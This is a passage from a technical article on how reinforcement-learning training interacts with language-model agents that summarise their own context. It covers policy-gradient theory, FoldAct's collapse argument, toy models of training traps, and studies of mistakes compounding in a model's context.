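# When a reinforcement-learning policy writes its own observations: feedback loops and training collapse

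## How an agent comes to read what it has written

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps. At each step, the model calls a tool such as a search engine, receives the result as text, and chooses what to do next. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. Many agents therefore write a summary of the work so far, drop the older text, and continue from the summary, which is called compaction or folding. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that led to a good score more likely. This training changes all the model's outputs, including the summaries it will read later. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop can cause training to collapse, although the SUPO and CompactionRL papers describe training similar agents without FoldAct's remedy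 and report no collapse.

### A search agent at its limit

*ReSum* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) gives an example of a question that takes many searches. The agent must find the literary work that draws on the life of a certain painter. The painter had an elder sister and a father who died of heart disease. He had five children with his wife, but the marriage broke down and he had three more relationships. The agent has two tools, one that returns the top ten results for a query and one that opens a page and extracts the relevant evidence. Each round adds the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output to the context.

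A window of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills quickly this way. Wu and colleagues examined runs of WebSailor-7B, a small open search agent, on BrowseComp, a hard browsing benchmark. Successful runs generally fit in the window, while failed ones often exceeded it. Hard questions also take more searching, so the limit may not have caused all of those failures.

Suppose the agent has reached 28,500 tokens, the point at which a baseline agent in *ContextPilot* (2026) stops to summarise. It has read about two painters. The first fits the clues about the father and the children; the second had no elder sister, so the agent has ruled him out. The model summarises this in a few hundred words, and the software deletes the pages, the queries and the reasoning, leaving only the question and the summary. The agent chooses its next step, such as a search for novels about the first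 painter, using only these. If the summary left out the second painter, the agent may spend its next ten searches ruling him out again. If it recorded a guess about the first painter as fact, nothing left in the context contradicts it.

The model writes the summary and later reads it, using the same weights for both. It writes the summary with the full history in its context (the complete record of the task, its actions and the replies), then acts on a compressed context containing the question and the summary. *RECAP* (2026) separates the two roles in its prompt, which gives the model its own summary after compaction with a note attributing it to "another agent".

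Details vary between designs. The *RECAP* prompt also keeps the last few turns. In *AutoCompact* (2026), a coding agent can choose to compact its context after finishing a stage of the work, before the window fills. Wu and colleagues use a separate 30-billion-parameter model to write the summaries, so their agent only reads them. The baseline agent in *ContextPilot* writes its own summaries, and training shapes both these summaries and its searches.

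### What training adjusts

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a given input. Its observation is whatever it receives before acting, which here means the context. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the question to the final answer, and the trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in that attempt. The return is the total reward for the episode. For search agents this is usually a single task reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so thirty searches and two summaries may all share a single reward.

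The advantage of an action is the amount by which it turned out better than expected in that situation. A policy-gradient update changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimate as the average over a batch of

∇ log π(a | s) · A,

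where s is the observation, a the action, A its advantage, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights of the policy π. For an agent that compacts, s has to be the context that the policy really had at that moment, summary included.

Collecting episodes is slow, so proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes several passes over each batch. Once the weights have changed, the policy being trained is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, given the same observation. If the old policy issued a certain search query with probability 0.20 and the new one issues it with probability 0.30, the ratio is 1.5.

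PPO also clips the ratio to a range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, commonly with ε = 0.2. If the query had a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the query's probability passes 0.24. If the advantage was negative, the objective stops growing once the probability falls below 0.16. In the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, while training with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not bound the ratio itself.

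PPO needs an estimate of the expected result, and usually trains a second network to produce it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use that network. The policy attempts the same question several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Because GRPO compares each attempt only with others in its group, it often runs with many samples per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

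Compaction complicates credit assignment. An episode with two compactions splits into three segments, each opening with a different context, and only the last ends in an answer that can be scored. Wu and colleagues compute one advantage for the whole episode and apply it to all three segments. If the policy also writes the summaries, a careless summary gets credit whenever the episode succeeds, and a good one gets blamed whenever a later search goes wrong. These errors tend to average out only over many episodes.

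### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two agree, and its value depends on which of them comes first.

Let the search agent have two options, to answer now or to search again. With the full history in its context it takes each with probability 0.5; call this distribution F. With only the summary it answers with probability 0.99 and searches with probability 0.01; call this C. Then

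KL(C‖F) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

KL(F‖C) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

As the probability of searching under the summary approaches zero, KL(C‖F) levels off at about 0.69, while KL(F‖C) grows without limit. The two differ because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. KL(F‖C) is therefore large when an agent reading the summary gives almost no probability to an option that is reasonably likely under the full history, and KL(C‖F) is large when the agent favours an option that the full history makes very unlikely.

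KL terms serve more than one purpose in training. The usual kind compares two policies on the same context, to keep the trained model close to an earlier version of itself. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first in the KL term, while *DeepSeekMath* puts the trained policy first. A consistency term, the remedy in *FoldAct*, compares one policy on two contexts, the compressed one and the full history. A curve labelled "KL" in a training log could be either kind, and the two can move independently.

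### From growing contexts to trained memories

The simplest agents append everything to the context. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems with this: computation and memory use grow with the text, the context becomes longer than any the model was trained on, and irrelevant material dilutes the model's attention. Earlier remedies added a summariser or a searchable store, which developers typically trained separately from the agent. In mid-2025 two groups instead trained a single model to rewrite a memory as it worked.

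Zhou and colleagues published first, in June. At every turn their model writes an "internal state", which combines notes and reasoning, followed by a search query. Once it has written the next state, the software deletes the previous state, query and results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on pairs of questions and rewarded only correct answers. The notes affect the reward indirectly, because the model can't use a fact in its answer if it failed to carry that fact forward. On tasks that string sixteen questions together, the trained model got 1.97 right on average, against 0.57 for an off-the-shelf model twice its size, and its peak context was about 27% as long. Two out of sixteen is a poor score, but the training tasks never contained more than two questions.

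Deleting text during an episode also makes the importance ratio harder to compute. Zhou and colleagues join the turns of an episode into one long sequence and mask it so that each token's probability depends only on the text that was still in the context when the model produced that token. The reconstruction numbers token positions slightly wrong, but they accept this error because the exact version would slow training considerably.

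A month later, *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it overwrites a memory of 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers the question using only that memory. Each step fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens. The reward is based on the final answer, and the resulting advantage applies to every memory-writing step before it. After training on documents of about 60,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 81% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 72% on texts of 3.5 million. The same procedure without reinforcement learning lost accuracy substantially as the documents grew, so much of the accuracy on long texts came from training the model to write its memory.

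MemAgent and MEM1 differ in what the memory can affect. MemAgent receives its chunks in a fixed order regardless of what it has written, so a bad memory can harm only later memories and the answer. In MEM1, as in the painter example, the memory also influences the next search and therefore which pages the agent receives.

### One loop inside the episode, another across updates

Self-conditioning, in which a policy's output becomes part of its own later input, happens on two timescales. Within an episode, the weights stay fixed, but each summary influences the next search, and the next summary draws on both the earlier summary and the new pages. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop between an agent's decisions and its memory, in which a single bad entry can do damage for many steps. For example, an agent that has noted the wrong painter will search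 for novels about him, and its next summary will probably contain several facts about him. This loop occurs without training in any deployed agent that compacts its context, and it ends with the episode.

The loop across updates occurs only when the weights change. Developers run a batch of episodes in which the policy writes summaries, then update the policy on that batch. The updated policy writes different summaries, perhaps shorter ones, so the next batch contains contexts that the old policy would seldom have produced, and developers compute the next update on those. For example, if brief summaries happened to coincide with success in the first batch, the update would make brevity more likely, and the summaries might begin to omit painters the agent had already ruled out. The agent reading them would then repeat old searches and run out of its allowance, and developers would compute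 the following update from episodes in which it had worked from poor notes.

Nothing in this guarantees a downward spiral. Summaries that lead to failure earn negative advantages, and training then makes them less likely, which is the ordinary way in which reinforcement learning corrects a mistake. The same loop can also run upwards, with better notes producing more successes and so more reinforcement for good notes. Much depends on whether the correction arrives in time. Under GRPO it can fail to arrive: if the notes become so poor that every attempt at a question fails, all the advantages in that group are zero, and the group contributes nothing towards undoing the damage. (Loops in which a model generates its own reward, or the corpus for its own next round of training, are separate subjects.)

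### Collapse as it appears in the logs

Training collapse is a fall in average reward or output quality that lasts for many updates. Response length may rise sharply at the same time, the model repeats itself, and KL values that had been steady begin to swing. Shao and colleagues report repetitive output and unstable KL values from a run without their consistency term.

The fall has to last, because healthy runs can also have temporary drops. In the training of MEM1, the number of searches dropped sharply at around step 150 while the reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to search less because this gave it fewer chances to break the required output format. After step 200, the searches increased again and the reward rose faster than before. Someone watching only the search count might have stopped the run at step 180, before this improvement.

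The symptoms also do not identify a cause. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated policy-gradient steps on the same data, without clipping or a penalty, often led to destructively large updates. Their policies controlled simulated robots, whose observations came from a physics engine and contained no text the policies had written.

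## Does a self-written context break the assumptions of policy-gradient training?

Policy-gradient methods allow for observations that depend on the policy, and their estimates stay unbiased on fresh data if training treats each self-written summary as an action. In support of FoldAct, Shao and colleagues argue instead that compaction violates an assumption of PPO and biases its updates. They reason that in standard reinforcement learning the environment supplies the observations, whose distribution does not depend on the policy, and that self-written summaries break this independence. They are right that the observations shift, but their conclusion does not follow. The remaining risks depend mostly on how large the updates are and on whether the summaries receive a training signal at all.

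### FoldAct's two equations

Let s_t be the context at step t, θ the current weights and θ_old the weights that collected the batch. The first of the two equations, number 10 in the paper, is

p(s_t | π_θ) ≠ p(s_t | π_θ_old).

The updated policy will get a different mix of contexts from the old one. If the old policy noted the ruled-out painter in 80% of its summaries and the new policy does so in 60%, the share of contexts without that note doubles from 20% to 40%.

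Equation 11 concerns the importance ratio ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_θ_old(a_t | s_t):

E[ρ_t(θ)] with s_t from p(· | π_θ) ≠ E[ρ_t(θ)] with s_t from p(· | π_θ_old).

Shao and colleagues take this to mean that the ratio is biased, which "breaks the unbiasedness guarantee of policy gradient methods". They also argue that the loop across updates becomes a vicious cycle of worse summaries and lower rewards. In their view, earlier methods, including SUPO, do not account for this because they treat a summary like any other action.

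Equation 10 is true of almost any agent that learns. A robot that learns to walk faster reaches different parts of the room. A search agent that never summarises reads different pages once it changes its queries, and its context also contains its own earlier reasoning. The policy gradient theorem already accounts for such changes. As stated in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026), it averages over the states that the current policy visits. The theorem does need a fixed rule for what happens next, given a state and an action, but compaction doesn't change that rule.

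### The gradient when summaries count as actions

Write an episode as a sequence of contexts and actions, where an action a_t may be a tool call, a summary or the final answer. Its probability is

P_θ(τ) = μ(s_1) · Π π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Π P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where μ is the distribution of questions and P gives the next context. P covers both the search engine and the software that edits the context. When the action is a summary, the software sets the next context to the question plus that summary. This replacement is mechanical and involves none of the policy's weights.

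The expected reward is J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ), summed over all possible episodes. To differentiate it, use the identity ∇P_θ = P_θ ∇ log P_θ. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the terms for μ and P vanish because they don't contain θ. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

The gradient still accounts for a summary's effect on later contexts, through R(τ). If episodes succeed 50% of the time after a summary that mentions the second painter and 30% of the time after one that omits him, the first kind of summary earns more reward on average. The summary's log-probability term carries that difference into the weight update, so there is no need to differentiate through the later contexts.

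One episode sampled from the current policy therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The sum has to include the summary tokens, and the training code has to compute each probability under the context the policy actually had. GRPO departs slightly from this formula by dividing by the group's standard deviation, whether or not the agent writes summaries.

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, the SUPO paper, had proved this result for language-model agents about two months before FoldAct appeared. They define the next context by a rule with three cases:

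- While the context is shorter than a threshold of L tokens, the software appends the latest action and its result.
- When the context reaches L, the software also appends an instruction to summarise.
- Once the model has responded to that instruction, the context becomes the original prompt followed by the summary.

An episode with I summaries then splits into I + 1 segments. Let t_1, …, t_I be the steps at which the model writes a summary, with t_0 = 0 and t_{I+1} = T, the last step. The gradient is

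∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ_{i=1}^{I+1} Σ_{t=t_{i−1}+1}^{t_i} ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

From the second segment on, each context s_t begins with the prompt and the previous summary. The last action of every segment except the final one is a new summary. The reward for the whole episode multiplies every term.

This version comes from the proof in the appendix of Lu and colleagues' paper. The theorem in their main text separates the tool-use terms from the summary term but puts the summary term inside the sum over turns. Read literally, it would count the summary of a segment with ten tool calls ten times. The proof and their training objective both count it once, so the error is only in the notation and the result holds. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 under a new title, *Beyond the Context Window*.

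*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general theorem for agents whose memory need not be text. The environment's replies and rewards can depend on the entire history, but the agent chooses each action from an internal state alone, which it updates from the previous state, the last action and the newest observation. The gradient has one term for updating the state and another for choosing the action, and a single episode again gives an unbiased estimate. The theorem allows the same parameters to control both, as they do in a language model that reads its own summaries.

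Kar and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges, in the sense that the gradient shrinks towards zero. Training can therefore settle on a poor policy if the gradient vanishes there. The proof also requires a small step size. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, with thirty steps per episode and rewards of at most 1, their formula limits the step size to about 0.00005. This is a worst-case limit, and there is no equivalent for a large language model. The theorem therefore rules out bias in the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that training will be stable at practical step sizes.

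A critic, the second network that PPO usually trains to estimate the expected result, can also introduce bias. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the actual outcome does not bias the policy's average update. Many implementations, however, replace part of the outcome with the critic's estimate for the next step, which can mislead the policy when the critic receives too little information. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates this effect exactly for a control problem with a single adjustable parameter. The policy settled at the best value, 1.649, when the critic had the full state, but at 24.79 when it did not. The size of the error is specific to that problem, but an agent that compacts its context faces the same kind of risk if its critic receives only the summary. Two quite different histories can lead to the same summary, and the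 critic has to give both the same value. SUPO avoids this risk because it has no critic.

### What the importance ratio leaves out

Equation 11 is about reused data, so the result for fresh episodes does not settle it. Take any single context s and let the old policy choose the action. The average ratio is

Σ π_old(a | s) · [π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] = Σ π_θ(a | s) = 1,

provided the old policy gives some probability to every action that the new one might take. Consider again the query whose probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30. All other actions together fell from 0.80 to 0.70, so the average ratio is 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1. Since the average is 1 in every context, it is also 1 for any mix of contexts. The two sides of equation 11 are equal, however much the summaries have changed.

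The equation does not specify which policy chooses the actions. If the new policy chooses them on the left-hand side, the average there becomes 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.875 = 1.0625, and the two sides do differ. But the same gap would appear if the mix of contexts had not changed, because it comes from the change in the actions, so it is not evidence about summaries.

A similar argument is better than the one Shao and colleagues make. PPO corrects for the change in the probability of the current action, but not for the change in the probability of reaching the context in which the agent takes it. An exact correction would also multiply the probability ratios of all the earlier tokens, including those in the summaries. In a long episode, that product varies too much to be useful. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and if each becomes 1% less likely, it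 is about 0.00004. PPO uses only each token's own ratio, so its updates are biased once the weights differ from those used to collect the batch. This bias also affects agents that never summarise, and it resets to zero with each new batch.

### How far a step can be trusted

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the work that led to PPO, put a limit on the damage this omission can do. They begin with an exact identity. The new policy's expected return equals the old policy's return plus the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. Nobody knows which states those are until the new policy has run, so they substitute the states that the old policy visited:

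L(π_new) = η(π_old) + Σ ρ_old(s) Σ π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a).

Here η is the expected return, L is the surrogate, ρ_old(s) measures how often the old policy visits s, and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. When the new policy equals the old one, L and η have the same value and gradient, so a small enough step that improves L also improves η. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for language models and calls the surrogate a first-order approximation, reliable within a small region around the old policy.

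For larger steps, Schulman and colleagues prove that

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] · α².

The quantity α is the largest change in the policy in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities. The quantity ε is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to language-model agents. The bound covers summaries without modification because a summary is an action and the context that follows it is a state.

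In practice, though, the bound guarantees very little. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a policy that changes by at most 0.01 in any state, the penalty is 3.96, while the reward can only range from 0 to 1. Search agents often receive a single undiscounted reward at the end (γ = 1), which makes the bound undefined. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would force very small steps. Their practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies over states the old policy visited.

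For an agent that compacts, that average covers only the kinds of summary the old policy tended to write. If an update makes the agent start writing very short notes, the average KL can stay low while the new policy behaves badly on those notes, because hardly any of them were in the batch. The shift in summaries can also be large even when each token's probabilities change little. If they change by at most 0.005 on the scale used for α, the distributions over whole 500-token summaries can still end up as much as 0.92 apart, where 1 means no overlap. Much of that difference may be harmless rewording, and long chains of reasoning shift in the same way, but small changes per token do not guarantee that the agent will be working from familiar contexts.

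### Compared with other kinds of non-stationarity

"Non-stationary" can describe several situations that need different remedies. The table compares them by whether the environment's response to a given action changes, and by what is correct about an update that uses fresh episodes.

| Source of change | Response to a given action | Gradient on fresh episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The environment drifts, as when a search engine updates its index | Changes regardless of the policy | Correct for the environment as it is now, which may soon be out of date |
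| Another agent is learning too | Changes as the other agent learns | Correct against the other agent's current behaviour, but ignores how it will adapt |
| The policy visits different states, as when new queries bring new pages | Fixed | Correct |
| The policy writes different summaries, and training includes them | Fixed | Correct |
| The policy writes different summaries, and training leaves them out | Fixed | Missing the term for the summaries |

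By this comparison, a self-written context with trained summaries is ordinary state-visitation shift. But it also resembles training alongside other learning agents, because the way the model writes summaries keeps changing while it learns to use them, and the reverse is also true. If the writer and reader had separate weights, each would be part of the other's environment. With shared weights, the full gradient includes both roles, but an update that improves one can disturb the other. Search actions and reasoning usually make up most of the tokens, so an update driven mainly by them may change how the model summarises.

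Compaction also differs from an ordinary change of state in what it destroys. A search agent that opens the wrong page still has the earlier pages in its context. After compaction, as Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, point out, a detail that the summary omits is gone unless the agent comes across it again. They prove a limit on the resulting loss:

E|V*(H) − V*(z)| ≤ [√2 · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √I.

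V*(H) is the best return achievable with the full history, V*(z) is the best achievable with the summary, and R_max is the largest reward possible at any step. I is the largest amount of information about the task, at any step, that the history contains and the summary lacks. If nothing relevant is missing, I is zero and compaction does not reduce the best achievable return. Otherwise the bound is very loose. If the summary omits a single yes-or-no fact, I can be as large as 0.69, and with γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1 the bound is about 118, although no two returns in that setting can differ by more than 20. Losing this information lowers the best return the agent can reach but does not bias the gradient, and training can still teach the writer to keep the missing fact.

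That correction depends on the summaries being part of the training loss. Developers can mask them out, so that only tool calls and answers contribute to the update. If a separate, frozen model writes the summaries, as in ReSum, masking is correct, because the summaries do not depend on the weights in training. If the same model writes them, the update lacks the term

E[ R · Σ ∇ log π_θ(summary | context) ].

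The model's summaries will still change, since every update changes the shared weights, but the reward no longer corrects them when they get worse. Clipping doesn't help either, because the code never computes an importance ratio for the masked tokens. This version of FoldAct's cycle has the firmest theoretical basis, but it doesn't describe methods like SUPO, which train the summary tokens.

### A trap without a fall

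Correct gradients can still lead to a poor result. DeWeese and Qu show this with a two-state example. The policy receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays on the left, no penalty for staying on the right, and a penalty of 2 for switching sides. It cannot tell the two states apart, so it must choose "right" with the same probability θ in both. The best policy is to go right every time, but near θ = 0 the gradient points the other way. Moving right once and then returning to the left adds a penalty of 4 and brings no benefit. The benefit comes only from choosing "right" several times in a row, and when θ is tiny, this is too unlikely to affect the gradient. In their setting, training that starts below about θ = 0.32 ends with a policy that always goes left. They argue that the same problem affects cooperating agents that each see only part of the situation.

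A writer and a reader can get stuck in the same way. The following model is invented for illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real system. A task depends on one fact. The summary keeps the fact with probability w, and the reader relies on the summary with probability r. If the reader relies on it and the fact is there, the agent succeeds, and if the fact is missing, it fails. If the reader ignores the summary, it succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected reward is

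J = rw + 0.3(1 − r).

Its gradient is ∂J/∂w = r and ∂J/∂r = w − 0.3. The writer improves at a rate proportional to how often the reader uses its summaries, and the reader learns to use them only if they keep the fact more than 30% of the time. For simplicity, each update adds 0.1 times the exact gradient directly to w and r and keeps both between 0 and 1.

If training starts at w = 0.1 and r = 0.05, where J = 0.29, r falls to 0.03 after one step, about 0.01 after two, and 0 after three. Over the same three steps, the writer's w rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, while J rises from 0.290 to 0.294, 0.298, and then 0.300, where it stays. The reader ignores the summaries because they are poor, which leaves the writer with no signal to improve them.

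Another run starts at w = 0.2 and r = 0.5. J is initially only 0.25, worse than in the first run, but the reader uses the summaries often enough for the writer to learn. The reader's reliance, r, falls to about 0.48 while w climbs past 0.3. Both then rise, and J reaches 1 after 17 steps.

The two runs diverge because w + r starts above 0.3 in one and below it in the other. Each step multiplies the difference w + r − 0.3 by 1.1, so a positive difference keeps growing and a negative one keeps getting more negative until r reaches zero. In a real language model, r would approach zero without reaching it, and escape would be very slow rather than impossible.

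In the first run, the reward rises slightly and then plateaus. This is a trap rather than a training collapse, because the reward never falls. Sufficiently small steps along the exact gradient cannot cause a collapse, because each one raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged.

### A fall that the surrogate misses

To get a fall from the same model, something has to go wrong with the update. Start at w = 0.6 and r = 0.5, where J = 0.45. The summaries are now good enough to justify more reliance, so suppose that an update raises r to 0.8. A surrogate that covers only the reader's tokens assumes that the summaries stay as they were and predicts

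J = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54.

But the reader and the writer share weights, and suppose that the same update happens to cut w to 0.2. The true value is

J = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22.

The update halved the reward when it should have raised it. The reader now relies more on summaries that have become much worse.

Most of the error comes from leaving the writer out of the surrogate. A surrogate that included the summary tokens would have predicted 0.34, which is well below the starting point and would have been a reason to reject the step. The remaining drop, from 0.34 to 0.22, is the product of the two changes, −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12. No surrogate based on the old policy's contexts can include this drop, because it comes from the new reader acting on the new writer's summaries.

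The exact gradient at the starting point would have raised both w and r, so the fall in w must have another cause, such as masked summary tokens, a noisy estimate from too few episodes, or a step too large for the first-order approximation to hold. With ε = 0.2, PPO's clipping would also remove the incentive to raise r past 0.6, so a change this large would probably take several updates.

The fall is temporary if training includes the summaries from then on. The reader relies on the writer 80% of the time, so the writer's gradient is strong. Within two steps of 0.1, w is back above 0.3, and the run continues towards J = 1. If the summaries remain masked and w stays at 0.2, the reader learns to ignore them, and its reliance falls by 0.01 per step, reaching zero after 80 steps. The reward recovers from 0.22 to 0.30 but never returns to 0.45. By then the agent is in the trap, and adding the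 summaries to the loss would no longer help, because the writer gets no gradient when the reader ignores it.

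## Errors that compound in the context while the weights stay fixed

A language model can get worse during a single task even though its weights don't change, because its earlier mistakes stay in the context and make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured this on a task so simple that most models get a single step right almost every time.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

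The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model replies with the total of the values of all the words named so far. If "alarm" has the value 88 and "coach" has the value −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The model needs no outside knowledge or plan, and in the basic version it has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

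Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would take 69 turns to fail that often.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline comes from new mistakes. The cause could be the growing length of the context or the mistakes it contains. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower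 than on the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the fraction of wrong replies increased, which is self-conditioning within an episode. They attribute this to models learning in training to continue a text in the most likely way, since the likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

Larger models coped better with long contexts, but the planted mistakes affected them no less than smaller models and, if anything, more. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that even wrong answers picked at random, which need not resemble the model's own mistakes, could lower its accuracy when they appeared as its earlier replies. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance dropped by at least another 14%.

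### Thinking and other remedies

Some models can write long reasoning, usually called thinking, before each reply, and the software then removes it from the history. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that removing old reasoning may let the model start each turn afresh. The Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step and kept that reasoning in the context, remained sensitive to planted mistakes. That fits the second explanation, although the two families also differ in their training.

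Thinking offers less protection when the context contains whole failed solutions. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect drafts of a solution and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one incorrect draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

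Most of those drafts came from other models, but Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answer, and the model's accuracy declined over the rounds. When it instead solved each problem several times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

With majority voting, the model drew several replies at each turn and kept the most common one. This gave only a marginal gain on the running sum, much less than step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens. All the replies at a turn come from the same history, so voting can cancel random errors but not a bias that the history introduces into all of them.

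Sinha and colleagues also asked the models to recheck the previous total before each new addition. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner and led to a sharper drop later. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. Gemma3-12B became more accurate as the window shrank, because fewer old mistakes remained in the context. This simple form of compaction suits the task unusually well, since the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. A search agent using the same method would lose the pages it had read earlier.

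Removing old replies also seems to work better than telling a model to disregard them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) studied models that answer a series of questions about a video. Telling one open model to ignore its earlier answers didn't help, and its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. Deleting or masking those answers helped about as much as having the user point out which were wrong.

### How far this carries over to agents

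Real agents also repeat their mistakes, but the cause is harder to establish. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective and cover only failed runs. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that a hard task can cause both the early mistakes and the final failure. Its remedy is to restart agents from the same environment state, with the same number of actions left, and vary only the history they read.

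There is some direct evidence that the text of a failed action affects what a model does next. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but adding a second copy of the failed call strengthened the effect.

Deleting a mistake from the context can create a different problem for agents that change their environment. If a coding agent overwrites the wrong file and the software removes that step from the agent's context, the file is still wrong and the agent has no record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes the record of a mistake from its lasting effect in the world, and notes that experiments with planted histories could not separate the two because they had no environment.

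Errors in the context do not always compound. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models reading their own earlier replies with the same models reading the correct ones. Averaged over all prompts, the correct history did not significantly improve replies on the study's main measure of overlap with the reference text. With one overly detailed prompt, however, replies deteriorated within ten turns and did not recover when the models read their own history, but remained stable for all 36 turns when they read the correct history.

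### A wrong value that stays wrong

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step task with thinking off. Each reply began with a count of the records so far. The model made no counting errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps), and a second machine gave the same result.

Around step 100, Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high some 16 to 20 steps later, because the model was correctly adding 1 to a wrong number each time. In another 20 runs, an exact reminder of the last valid count came before every later message, and the model returned to the true count within two steps each time.

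A single reminder was less reliable than a reminder before every message. When blocks of irrelevant text before each message had caused the counting errors, one reminder after the first error corrected the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. With the reminder before every message, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs.

The measure in the running-sum experiment would have scored most of these wrong counts as correct, because it checks only whether the latest step was right. Both effects matter for an agent that compacts its context, since a false statement in a summary may encourage further false statements and may also survive unchanged through a series of otherwise careful summaries. The reminders came from software that tracked the true count, but a search agent has no such source for the facts in its notes.

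### When the summary drops the evidence

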